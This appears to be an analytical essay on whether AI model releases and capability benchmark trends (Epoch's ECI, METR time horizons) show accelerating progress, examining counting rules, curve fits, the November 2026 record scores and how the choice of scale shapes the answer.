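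A single disputed model can also change the result. Anthropic's 14% would fall to 7% with one more recent release and rise to 24% with one fewer. SwiftAlerts also published ten days before the quarter ended, and its measurement period began about ten weeks before the first Claude and GPT-4 appeared. Anthropic's figure is 11% if the period runs from Claude's launch to 20 June and includes only releases after that launch.

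Independence is a questionable assumption too. Companies sometimes release models in clusters, which makes a burst more likely than the formula implies. In the first week of September 2026, Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI all launched new models within three days, according to the Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家, *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显*, 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that all the companies were speeding up, but attributed part of the recent rush to people returning from their summer holidays. A company that releases models on a regular schedule, however, has fewer bursts than the formula predicts. If Anthropic had spaced its 13 releases evenly, no four-quarter period could have contained six.

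The release rate may have changed even though the data don't rule out a constant one. If Anthropic had doubled its pace at the start of the last four quarters, at least seven of its 13 releases would have to fall in those quarters to rule out a constant rate at the 5% level, and that would happen only about a third of the time. SwiftAlerts' data are therefore compatible both with no change and with a doubling at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

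Releases after June 2026 are a fairer test of Mollick's claim, because he had already made it. Mark Sullivan's Fast Company article *لماذا تتوالى إصدارات نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي؟* (2026), which a newspaper published in Arabic, compares the first and second halves of the year ending 22 September. Anthropic's average gap between flagship models fell from 46 days to 26, while OpenAI's rose from 46 to 51. The time between entirely new flagships barely changed for either company.

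OpenAI's average also hides large differences between gaps. The company released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, GPT-5.6 on 9 July, GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna together on 22 September. The gaps of 77, 56 and 19 days average 51, the number Sullivan reported. By this average OpenAI slowed down in the second half of the year, but each gap was shorter than the one before, and most of the 77-day gap fell in the first half. The final gap is short because Sol and Luna, which are cheaper versions of Astra, count as a new release. Without them the average would be 67 days.

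### How the counting rule changes the answer

Epoch AI's table allows a broader count of releases that includes small models and dated revisions as well as flagships. It covers only models with enough benchmark results, so the count is incomplete. Anthropic had 6 releases in the year to June 2024, 3 in the year to June 2025 and 10 in the year to June 2026. Over the same periods, OpenAI had 4, 10 and 10, and Google had 5, 11 and 7.

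On this count, Anthropic sped up in the last year, OpenAI did not, and Google slowed down. Anthropic had 13 launches in the last two years, 10 of them in the second year. If its rate had been constant, the chance of at least 10 falling in the second year would be 5%. Using all three years, the chance of at least 10 of its 19 launches falling in the final year is about 6%. This is somewhat stronger evidence for Anthropic than SwiftAlerts' data provide, though the same worry about hindsight applies. OpenAI's acceleration disappears under the broader rule because SwiftAlerts left out many of the smaller releases OpenAI made in 2024 and early 2025.

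Mollick may have been using a narrower rule than either. In *the twilight of the chatbots*, a mid-2026 issue of his newsletter One Useful Thing, he remarked that Google had not released a new model for some time. Google had launched Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May, but it scored 154.4 on the ECI, just below the 154.6 of Gemini 3.1 Pro from February, so Google had gone several months without improving on its best score. Someone who counts only models that beat a company's previous best would see a pause in the same quarter that SwiftAlerts saw as a sprint.

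Companies also sell the same generation of technology in several sizes. On 9 July 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 as three models: Sol, the flagship; Terra, for everyday use; and Luna, the cheapest. Depending on the rule, this counts as one release or three. None of them set a record on the ECI, where they scored 161.1, 158.9 and 156.2, because GPT-5.5 Pro had already reached 161.7 in April. LM Market Cap counts every tier, and in autumn 2026 it listed 32 releases by OpenAI over 180 days, 18 by Google and 16 by Anthropic. OpenAI has twice as many releases as Anthropic on that count but fewer on the SwiftAlerts count.

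The September releases were mostly of this sort. Engadget's *Anthropic and OpenAI announce more powerful (and cheaper) AI models* reported that Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna performed similarly to the companies' leading models at lower prices. Sullivan concluded that release frequency is a less reliable sign of progress because one technical advance can lead to a set of cheaper or specialised products. A cheaper model may still reflect real research, since getting the same results with less computing power is progress, but it is impossible to tell this from a price cut or a new label just by counting releases.

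Version numbers are no better a guide. The table shows each new Claude Opus model's gain on the ECI over the previous one.

| Model | Release date | ECI | Gain over the previous Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 150.0 | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 155.0 | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 155.9 | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 157.7 | 1.8 |
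| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | 161.6 | 3.9 |

Opus 4.6 was a bigger step than Opus 5, although only Opus 5 got a new whole number. In October 2024 Anthropic released an improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet without changing its name, and the score rose by 4.3 points. A rule based on version numbers would miss that release and include Opus 4.7. Google has made tiers even harder to classify. It sold Gemini 4 as Hydrogen, Argon and Carbon, then added Neon in November 2026. Willison noted that the comparison chart released with Neon left out Argon.

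### Pooled counts

Industry-wide counts produce the most dramatic figures. In September 2026, a chart that drew nearly a million views on X showed OpenAI and Anthropic together releasing a major model every 73 days in 2023 and every 18 days in 2026. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, shared it and commented that at this rate there would be one a day by early 2027. The Chinese outlet Xinzhiyuan (新智元) reported the chart and his comment in *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026).

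Mostaque's date does not follow from the chart. The gap between releases shrank by a factor of about four in three years. At that pace, it would take another six years to go from 18 days to one, which puts daily releases in 2032.

Xinzhiyuan's own count found that Anthropic had released eight flagship models and OpenAI six that year by 22 September, an average of one every 19 days for the two combined. Ten Chinese companies had released at least 28 more. Counting all 12 companies together shortens the average gap to about six days, even though no company has released models more often.

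The same effect creates a false trend when companies join the market. If four companies each release a model every 60 days, the industry's average gap between releases is 15 days. If four more companies join at the same pace, the gap halves to 7.5 days. A chart of that gap would show the release rate doubling, even though no company had started releasing models faster.

Following each company separately avoids this problem. *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) dates 67 flagship releases by seven companies between March 2023 and July 2026, and counts models launched together as one release.

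| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 to mid-July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap, seven companies pooled | 38 days | 29 days | 14 days | 8 days |
| Average gap, Anthropic | not given | 116 days | 55 days | 29 days |
| Average gap, OpenAI | not given | 103 days | 52 days | 35 days |

In Segreto's data, new entrants explain only part of the pooled trend, because Anthropic and OpenAI each released models much more often in 2026 than in 2024. His figures are better evidence of faster releases at the two companies than SwiftAlerts' short table. The gap between Google's releases widened in 2026. Segreto listed Meta as having released no frontier language model since Llama 4, the same doubtful omission as in SwiftAlerts' table.

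Segreto thought part of the change could happen only once, because it came from companies shipping small improvements as they went instead of saving them for a big annual launch. After that switch, a company needs another source of speed, such as faster training runs or automated research, to halve the gap between releases again. Segreto also projected each company's past pace into the future. Anthropic would reach daily releases in about 2031 and OpenAI in 2033. Google would reach them in 2029 if its fastest year were typical, but would never reach them if 2026 were typical.

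Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026), an automatically generated report, shows a different recent trend using a broader dataset, a public tracker of language models from ten companies. It counts 21 releases in 2023, 55 in 2024 and 84 in 2025. The first seven months of 2026 had 55 releases, a pace of about 94 a year.

| Dataset | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, scaled to a full year |
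|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segreto: flagships, seven companies | 8, from mid-March | 12 | 24 | 43 |
| Keenable: all tracked models, ten companies | 21 | 55 | 84 | 94 |

Both datasets show more releases every year, but the annual increase is growing in Segreto's (4, 12 and 19) and shrinking in Keenable's (34, 29 and 10). People could therefore cite them for opposite conclusions about whether growth in releases is speeding up or levelling off. Segreto's 2023 count starts in mid-March. Scaling it to a full year gives about 10 releases, which cuts his first increase from 4 to 2 but doesn't change the contrast in later years.

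Some published counts are too vague to use. Digital Applied (2026) reported at least 12 "substantive" frontier releases in the first quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the previous quarter. It also reported about three "meaningful" launches a week, or nearly 40 a quarter.

### Records and points gained

A count treats every release as equal, so it needs to be combined with a measure of how much each one improved. Segreto suggested looking for two things together: shorter gaps between releases, and a steady gain in capability per release. For the models that set new records, the relation is

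points gained per year = new records per year × average points per record.

If records become twice as frequent and each one brings half as much improvement, the frontier moves at the same speed as before.

Epoch AI's data for the two years to June 2026 come close to this pattern.

| Year to the end of | New ECI records | Points gained | Average points per record |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 5 | 17.5 | 3.5 |
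| June 2026 | 8 | 15.0 | 1.9 |

Records became 60% more frequent in the second year, but the frontier gained slightly less than in the first. Much of the first year's gain came from o1-mini, the reasoning model that raised the record from 130.0 to 136.6 in September 2024. From then until June 2025, about nine months, the frontier rose by 10.9 points. That is a rate of 14.6 points a year, close to the 15 points gained in the following year. Capability therefore rose at a roughly steady rate after reasoning models arrived, but in smaller and more frequent steps. A company that decided to release more often would produce this pattern. The increase in records could also be due to chance, because if records were equally likely in either year, at least 8 of 13 would fall in the second 29% of the time.

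Keenable counted records on a different index and found that the increase had partly reversed. The average of the last five gaps between leading models fell from 147 days at the end of 2024 to 16 days at the end of 2025, then rose to 28 days by July 2026. The fall is too large to attribute to chance, but the rise could easily be noise because each average covers only five gaps.

Epoch AI's table lists at least 17 new models released between 1 July and 13 August 2026, four of them on a single day. None scored higher than Claude Fable 5, which had set the record on 9 June, though the best of them, Claude Opus 5, came within a point of it. Neither the number of releases nor the unbroken record is much evidence about the underlying pace of research, because six weeks is too short a period to measure it.

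The gap between counts and capability is even clearer within companies. The table below compares each company's number of launches in Epoch AI's data with the rise in its own best score.

| Company | Launches, year to June 2025 | Launches, year to June 2026 | Points gained, year to June 2025 | Points gained, year to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3 | 10 | 13.0 | 19.5 |
| OpenAI | 10 | 10 | 18.7 | 14.2 |
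| Google | 11 | 7 | 18.7 | 8.8 |
| Meta | 4 | 1 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| DeepSeek | 4 | 3 | 17.4 | 7.3 |

Meta gained nearly twice as many points from one launch as it had from four the year before. It started the year well behind the leaders, so it could make a large gain by catching up. Anthropic launched more than three times as many models as it had the year before and gained 50% more points. OpenAI kept up its pace of launches and gained fewer points than the year before, although it set six of the eight records that year and Anthropic set only one.

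These figures support half of Mollick's claim, since Anthropic sped up on both measures and OpenAI on neither. But Anthropic's result depends heavily on when the year ends. Claude Fable 5 added 4.8 points three weeks before the end of June. Without it, Anthropic's gain would have been 14.7 points, only slightly more than the previous year's 13.0. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Fable 5 is more than six points wide, so the difference between the two years is uncertain even with it included.

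Measuring points gained can also miss an important release. *2026 in LLMs (so far)* (Willison, 2026) singles out Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, both from November 2025, as incremental improvements that made coding agents reliable enough for everyday use. Neither set a record on the ECI, where they scored 150.0 and 149.6, and GPT-5 had already reached 150.0 in August. If AI assistance speeds up research, a release like these could matter more than several that raised the record. Counting all releases gives it the same weight as any other, and counting only record-setting releases leaves it out.

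### When a model counts as released

Even the date of a release can be unclear. OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 to selected partners, then made it generally available on 9 July 2026. News Anyway's *AI Lab Product Releases Accelerate* (2026) says it arrived about two months after GPT-5.5, which came out on 23 April. If partners had GPT-5.6 before the end of June, counting from when they got it would move the release into the second quarter and raise OpenAI's number of recent releases in SwiftAlerts' table from 5 to 6. The chance of such a result under a constant rate would then fall from 18% to 10%. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, raise the same problem. The newsletter codingwithroby pointed out that nobody could download the Chinese company Moonshot's largest model when it launched in July, because the weights were promised only by the 27th.

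Governments can delay releases too. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary security review. According to codingwithroby, the review affected two of the five frontier launches in one 16-day period that summer. A review that holds back two models and then clears them together would create a gap in releases followed by a burst, even if the pace of research stayed the same. Companies have strong reasons to resist such delays. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy quoted in Willison (2026), argued that a company recovers much of a frontier model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up.

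Release dates also don't cover models that companies keep to themselves. If a company sped up its research but kept the results for internal use, its public count would stay flat and Mollick's test would miss any self-improvement. The test would also wrongly indicate self-improvement if a company merely began to release models it used to hold back.

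## Fitting trends to public capability scores

Release policy affects a trend fitted to test scores less than it affects a count of models, because a company can reach the same score through ten small releases or one large one. Epoch AI tested the public scores for acceleration in December 2025, April 2026 and September 2026, using a different method each time, and all three times found that the frontier began to improve about twice as fast around 2024. Scores up to June 2026 show no clear second speed-up, but in November a new model scored well above the trend.

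### A line with one bend

In December 2025 Epoch AI checked whether a line with one bend described its index, the ECI, better than a straight line. It took 149 models released over the previous four years and kept the 17 that had the best score when they came out. To these it fitted

score = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − τ),

where t is the date and τ is the breakpoint. The slope is b before τ and b + c after it. The two pieces meet at τ, so the line can bend but not jump. Epoch tried 5,000 possible breakpoints and kept the one that left the smallest squared errors.

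The best-fitting breakpoint was 8 April 2024. The frontier rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it, which is 1.85 times as fast. Epoch resampled the data at random many times and refitted the line each time. In the middle 90% of the results, the speed-up ranged from 1.3 to 3.1 times and the breakpoint from March 2023 to August 2024. The data are therefore much stronger evidence that progress sped up than of how much or when.

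A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, because it has two more adjustable parameters. Epoch allowed for this with two standard measures, AIC and BIC, which penalise each extra parameter and are lower for better models. The bend reduced AIC from 48.8 to 43.6 and BIC from 50.4 to 47.0. An AIC difference of d favours the better model by a factor of e^(d/2), which here is 13.5. But AIC penalises extra parameters too little when data are scarce. The usual correction adds 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1) to the AIC of a curve with k parameters and n data points. With 17 points, this cuts the factor to about 4, which is only moderate evidence for the bend.

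*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also found a break in April 2024, after which the slope was 1.95 times as steep. This was the clearest speed-up in the historical data, but it fell just short of the doubling that the paper's detection rule required. In simulations, the rule detected fourfold and eightfold accelerations only slightly sooner than a doubling. The share of models that sped up made more difference, with detection 27% faster when all of them did than when only a quarter did. A speed-up limited to one or two companies would therefore take longer to detect.

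### Eight curves compared by their forecasts

The December test did not consider curves that bend continuously. In April 2026, Epoch AI compared eight trend shapes on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics tests, and an index built from the coding benchmark WeirdML.

| Curve | Formula | What happens to the rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
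| Straight line | a + bt | Stays constant |
| Reasoning split | One straight line for reasoning models, another for the rest | Changes once, possibly with a jump in the score |
| Piecewise line | A straight line with at most one bend | Changes at most once |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
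| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Goes to infinity at date t₀ |

A flexible curve can fit the noise in past data and still predict badly, so Epoch judged the curves by their forecasts. It used an expanding window. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to the data up to June 2024 and forecast the later scores. It then added one observation at a time, refitting the curves and forecasting again, until the data ran out. At each step it calculated the root-mean-square error of the forecasts. Epoch chose in advance to rank the curves mainly on their forecasts for the next six months, a period long enough to test prediction but short enough to allow many forecasts.

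Readers can reproduce one step of this procedure with the scores Epoch AI published in September 2026. Suppose an analyst made a forecast when GPT-5 came out in August 2025. A single line through all 11 record-setting models since GPT-4 rises by 12.3 points a year, while a line through only the six reasoning models among them rises by 14.0 points. The table compares the two lines' forecasts for the records of the next six months.

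| Model | Actual score | Forecast from the single line | Forecast from the reasoning line |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 150.3 | 150.2 | 152.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 151.6 | 154.2 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 152.4 | 155.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.2 | 154.3 | 157.3 |

The typical error is 1.8 points for the single line and 1.4 for the reasoning line. The single line was nearly exact for GPT-5 Pro but too low for the other three, because its fit included the slow progress of 2023. The gap between the two methods is small, and a single step would not be enough to show which is better. Epoch bases its ranking on the average over many steps.

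Epoch also had to decide what counts as a data point. If every record counts equally, a year with eight records has more influence on the fit than a year with five. Epoch therefore prepared the data in four ways:

- **Records:** each model that beat all earlier ones.
- **Named releases:** the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record.
- **Daily best:** the highest score so far on every calendar day.
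- **Daily interpolated:** the same, but with the score rising evenly from one record to the next.

If the record is 150 and a new model scores 153 thirty days later, the daily best stays at 150 for a month and then jumps by three points, while the interpolated series rises by 0.1 points a day. Interpolation keeps frequent small releases from looking like faster progress. Epoch's main conclusions were the same for all four versions.

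Fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models gave the best forecasts on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. On these measures, reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. A single straight line gave the best forecasts on WeirdML.

Epoch tested how secure the ranking was by repeating it with one observation, or a tenth of the days, dropped at a time. It counted any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials as one of the best. Several accelerating curves met this threshold on each of the three measures.

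The test therefore left open whether progress sped up once, as the reasoning split implies, or is still speeding up, as an exponential or a hyperbola implies. The split's narrow win slightly favours a single change. But Epoch decided to separate reasoning models from the rest when it already knew that progress had sped up around the time they appeared, which gave the split an unfair advantage over the smooth curves.

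### Separate lines for reasoning and other models

In September 2026, Epoch AI updated the split with data up to the start of that month. It fitted one line to the 13 models that had each held the top score among reasoning models at some point. It fitted another to the ten that had each held the top score among non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The reasoning line rises by 14 points a year and the non-reasoning line by 6.

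The slower rate is below the December test's 8.3 points partly because the September data start later. The December data went back to 2021 and included the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, a gain of about 7 points in a year. The September line starts at GPT-4, just after that gain and just before a year with little improvement.

The September lines also help to explain why the December test put the break in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. When OpenAI released o1-mini on 12 September 2024, the reasoning line was at 137.3 and the other line at 132.6. The 4.7-point jump equals about nine months of progress at the old rate. The December test fits a line that can bend but not jump, so the line has to start climbing early to reach the higher level in time. The two September lines, if extended, cross in early February 2024. The December method would therefore produce an early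 breakpoint even if reasoning models caused the whole speed-up.

Reasoning models may not have caused all of the acceleration, because progress among non-reasoning models seems to have sped up too. The best non-reasoning score rose from 126.2 for GPT-4 to 130.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, or 3.0 points a year. It then rose to 137.6 for GPT-4.5 eight months later, or 11.1 points a year. Epoch's straight-line fit for these models is too low at both ends and too high in the middle, as it would be if the true trend curved upwards.

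The evidence for this is weak because GPT-4's score is very uncertain. If its true score is at the bottom of the 90% interval, the early rate was 7.3 points a year instead of 3.0. But some of what improved reasoning models, such as better training data or more reinforcement learning, may also have improved non-reasoning models. Either way, the change came in 2024, too early to support the causal claim.

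### Doubling times on METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, shows a similar change. METR originally estimated that it doubled every seven months, or grew by a factor of 3.3 each year. In December 2025, Epoch AI fitted a bent line to METR's data and found a 40% acceleration in October 2024.

METR's January 2026 revision, Time Horizon 1.1, added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the time horizon measured with the revised tasks doubled about every four months (about eightfold a year) for models released in 2024 and 2025, and about every three months (about sixteenfold a year) for models from 2025 alone.

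The revision changed the scores of old models, so part of the difference between seven months and four comes from the new measurements. The table shows three models that METR measured both ways.

| Model | Release | Original horizon | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | about 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

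On the original figures, the horizon doubled every 6.9 months between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and every 3.8 months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. On the revised figures, the doubling times are 5.7 and 3.7 months. For these models, the revision made early progress look faster and hardly changed the estimate for recent progress, so the speed-up between the two periods shrank from 1.8 times to 1.5. Comparing METR's old seven-month figure with its new four-month one overstates the acceleration, because the two figures come from different sets of tasks.

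The acceleration may also have been temporary. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* thought that METR's 80% horizon, the length of task a model can complete 80% of the time, barely moved after GPT-4, rose quickly while companies scaled up reinforcement learning, and returned to its earlier slope after o3 in April 2025. Todd judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly above the trend at 50% success, with a horizon of 14 hours, but on it or slightly below at 80%, with a horizon of one hour. Some METR staff suspected that measurement noise had inflated the latest 50% figures.

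METR's tasks became too easy to measure the best models in spring 2026, so the time horizon cannot show whether progress sped up again after that, but the ECI still can.

### Looking for a second speed-up

The simplest check is to divide the reasoning era in two and compare the slopes. In Epoch AI's data, the record score rose from 136.6 with o1-mini to 150.0 with GPT-5, a gain of 13.4 points in 329 days, or 14.8 points a year. It then rose to 162.5 with Claude Fable 5, a gain of 12.5 points in 306 days, or 14.9 points a year. By this measure, progress did not speed up between September 2024 and June 2026.

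The result depends on the choice of GPT-5 as the dividing point. The table repeats the calculation with two later ones.

| Dividing point | Points a year from o1-mini | Points a year to Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 14.8 | 14.9 |
| GPT-5 Pro, October 2025 | 12.8 | 18.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 13.9 | 16.9 |

GPT-5 Pro arrived two months after GPT-5 and scored only 0.3 points more. Dividing the data at GPT-5 Pro puts this slow stretch at the end of the first period, and the second period then looks 42% faster than the first. The starting point matters just as much. The rate up to GPT-5 is 11.5 points a year when measured from o1 in December 2024 instead of o1-mini, because the later start excludes the jump from o1-mini to o1, the largest single gain of the period.

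Fitting a line to all the records in each period makes the result depend less on the first and last models. The slope is 14.0 points a year up to GPT-5 and 16.7 from GPT-5 onwards. The difference is about 1.3 times its standard error, so ordinary scatter could easily produce it. A doubling of the pace would have been obvious by June 2026, but a 20% rise could have gone undetected.

Todd suggested watching whether the one or two big releases after Claude Mythos Preview were above trend on the ECI. Two candidates are GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5. A line through the reasoning records up to March 2026 gives a forecast of 159.4 for GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 161.7, and 161.1 for Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.5. Both scores were above the line, but by less than the uncertainty in a single model's score.

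### Slopes for individual companies

If AI assistance helps some companies more than others, the effect should be easier to see in each company's own best scores. The table uses Epoch AI's data up to mid-August 2026 and gives rates in points per year. The rates in the last two columns start from the same model and differ only in where they end.

| Company | Earlier rate | Later rate | Later rate with another end date |
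|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 13.5, from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4.5 | 23.2, to Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 | 15.3, to Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May |
| OpenAI | 15.3, from GPT-4o to GPT-5 Pro | 21.1, to GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April 2026 | 15.2, to 9 July |
| Google | 17.1, from Gemini 1.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro | 2.1, to 12 August 2026 | 5.5, to 13 August |

Anthropic appears to have sped up by 70% if the data end with Claude Fable 5, and by 13% if they end twelve days earlier. OpenAI's speed-up disappears if the period runs to 9 July, when the company released GPT-5.6 without beating its record from April. Google's later rate more than doubles if the period ends on 13 August, when Gemini 3.7 Flash came out, instead of the day before.

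A company's best score rises in steps, so its measured slope depends on whether the period ends just before or just after a release. The effect is larger over shorter periods. A 5-point release adds 10 points a year to a slope measured over six months, but only 2.5 points a year to one measured over two years.

Catching up also accounts for about a quarter of the 12.5 points that Anthropic gained between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Fable 5. Opus 4.5 was 3.1 points behind the best available model when Anthropic released it, and Fable 5 then took the lead. Todd gave the same possible explanation for Claude Mythos Preview, since Anthropic had been lagging on the index before it.

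Google's slowdown is just as hard to interpret. Between February and August 2026, its new entries in Epoch's table were all smaller models, such as the Flash series. Its researchers may have made steady progress that would show only in the next large model. The company slopes up to August 2026 therefore do not show whether AI assistance was giving Anthropic and OpenAI an advantage.

### The record of November 2026

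Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that it scored 174 on the ECI, higher than the earlier trend for reasoning models predicted. This raised the record by 11.5 points from Claude Fable 5's 162.5 in five months, or about 27 points a year, nearly twice the previous rate.

Epoch AI's trend line, fitted to records up to June, predicted a record of 168 for mid-November, with a 90% prediction interval from 164.5 to 174.1. The new score is almost at the top of that interval. If the old trend had continued, there would have been about a 5% chance of a record at least that high. At the old rate, the record would not have reached 174 until April 2027.

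The speed-up is smaller over a longer period, but still noticeable. The record rose by 23.7 points in the year to 9 November 2026, compared with 13.7 points in the year before. The difference depends partly on the cutoff date, because Gemini 3 Pro launched on 18 November 2025, just after the earlier year ended. If both years end on 18 November instead and the record stays at 174, the gains are 20.9 and 16.4 points.

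The record is unlikely to be just a fluke in the testing of one model, because two companies reached about the same level within weeks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) puts OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra alongside Claude Fable 5.2 at the top of the index, although neither met Epoch's standard for an employee on real tasks from Epoch's own work. Still, both scores come from the same index, so any distortion at the top of the scale would affect both.

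Such distortion is a real possibility because Epoch re-estimates every score as new results come in. In June 2026 ProPakistani reported Epoch's scores as 161 for Claude Fable 5 and 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro. By September those scores were 162.5 and 161.7. The order of models can change too. Epoch had Gemini 3 Pro two points ahead of GPT-5.2 in December 2025, but had GPT-5.2 slightly ahead in September 2026. Epoch has also changed its statistical method, as *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains. The new method gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty.

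Re-estimating the scores affects recent progress more than earlier progress. Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so the average rate between them stays at 17.7 points a year whatever new results show. Nothing fixes the scale above 150. If new data stretch that part of the scale, all progress since August 2025 looks faster, and a reader could mistake the change for an acceleration.

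GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, shows how much this could matter. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave its score as 166, close to the trend line's 165.3 for its release date. In November, Epoch put it at 169. The rise may reflect new test results for Astra alone, in which case Claude Fable 5's score would not have changed. But if the whole top of the scale moved up by three points, Claude Fable 5 would now score about 165.5. The record would then have risen by 8.5 points since June, or about 20 points a year instead of 27. That would still be faster than 14 points a year, but by much less.

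The November scores are the best evidence so far of a second speed-up, and their timing fits the causal claim. But two models released within weeks of each other are not enough to distinguish a lasting change from a one-time jump. Record scores over the following six months should be more informative. These are the scores to expect in May 2027 if Epoch does not re-estimate the scale.

| What happens after November 2026 | Record in May 2027 |
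|---|---|
| The frontier returns to the old trend line | About 175 |
| It keeps its lead over the line but rises at the old rate | About 181 |
| It continues at the rate seen since June 2026 | About 188 |

A single score is uncertain by about three points, so six months should be enough to tell these outcomes apart. Only the last would show that the faster pace had continued, and that pace could still be due to faster growth in computing power.

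## How the choice of scale and tasks affects the answer

A trend on the ECI can show acceleration only if a point means the same amount of progress at the top of the scale as at the bottom. Epoch AI intends this, but benchmark results alone can't establish it. The same progress could look like an acceleration or a slowdown on a different scale. The tasks matter too, because most evidence of a speed-up comes from mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers.

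### One series on three scales

Suppose a company releases one model a year, and each scores 10 points higher on the ECI than the last. The table converts these scores into time horizons, using Epoch's rule of thumb that 5 points equal one doubling. It also converts them into results on a benchmark with a difficulty of 130 and a slope of 0.1.

| Year | ECI | Time horizon | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
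| 1 | 130 | 15 minutes | 50% |
| 2 | 140 | 1 hour | 73% |
| 3 | 150 | 4 hours | 88% |
| 4 | 160 | 16 hours | 95% |
| 5 | 170 | 64 hours | 98% |

Progress is steady on the ECI and accelerates when measured in hours. On the benchmark it slows, with yearly gains of 23, 15, 7 and 3 percentage points. The order of the models is the same in every column.

If x is the score on one scale and y = g(x) is the score on another, where g always rises, then

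y″ = g″(x) × (x′)² + g′(x) × x″.

Here x′ is the rate of progress and x″ is its acceleration. When progress is steady on the first scale, x″ is zero, so progress on the second scale accelerates if g curves upwards and slows if it curves downwards. Only conversions of the form y = a + bx, like the one from Celsius to Fahrenheit, always preserve acceleration.

A sharp break in 2024 would be better evidence of acceleration than a gradual upward curve, because it is harder to attribute to the choice of scale. If the rate of progress doubles overnight on one scale, it also doubles on any smooth transformation of that scale, since the transformation's slope, g′, is the same just before and just after. But a dozen data points are too few to distinguish a sharp break from a gentle one, and the scale itself may have a kink at that point.

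### The argument that capability has no good scale

Gregory Lewis's *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) argues that no current measure can show how fast AI is improving in general. Such a measure would need an interval scale, on which each extra unit always means the same amount of improvement, as a degree does on a thermometer. It would also need close links from the test score to the ability being tested, and from that ability to what people care about. Someone who gets six out of ten maths questions right is probably better at maths than someone who gets four, but not 50% better.

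How much a gain in benchmark score counts on the ECI depends on an assumption that scores follow an S-shaped logistic curve as capability rises. Under this assumption, going from 88% to 98% on a benchmark counts for about twice as much as going from 27% to 50%. If capability rose in a straight line with the score, the first gain would count for less than half as much as the second. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the data as well as the logistic curve did, with both explaining about 87% of the variation in scores.

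Lewis thinks the choice between such curves makes little difference to the overall picture. He is more worried that the formula gives every benchmark the same shape of curve, apart from shifting and stretching it. Chess puzzles and coding tasks may not relate to general capability in the same way. Without the assumption of a shared shape, the data determine only the order of the models.

Time horizons have a different problem. In the figures Lewis uses, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6, released ten weeks later, had one of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to minutes, those ten weeks would have brought more progress than the whole previous history of AI. Lewis suggests that horizons grow exponentially because the time a person needs rises exponentially with a task's difficulty, so steady gains in ability multiply the horizon. He found that the horizon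 roughly doubled with each additional 6% of METR's tasks solved.

Intuition doesn't settle which scale is right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 at 1.6 times the size of the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, though many people found the earlier step more impressive. It suggests that sparse data on early models, or the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5, might explain the mismatch. Lewis thinks the step sizes just reflect the statistical model's assumptions.

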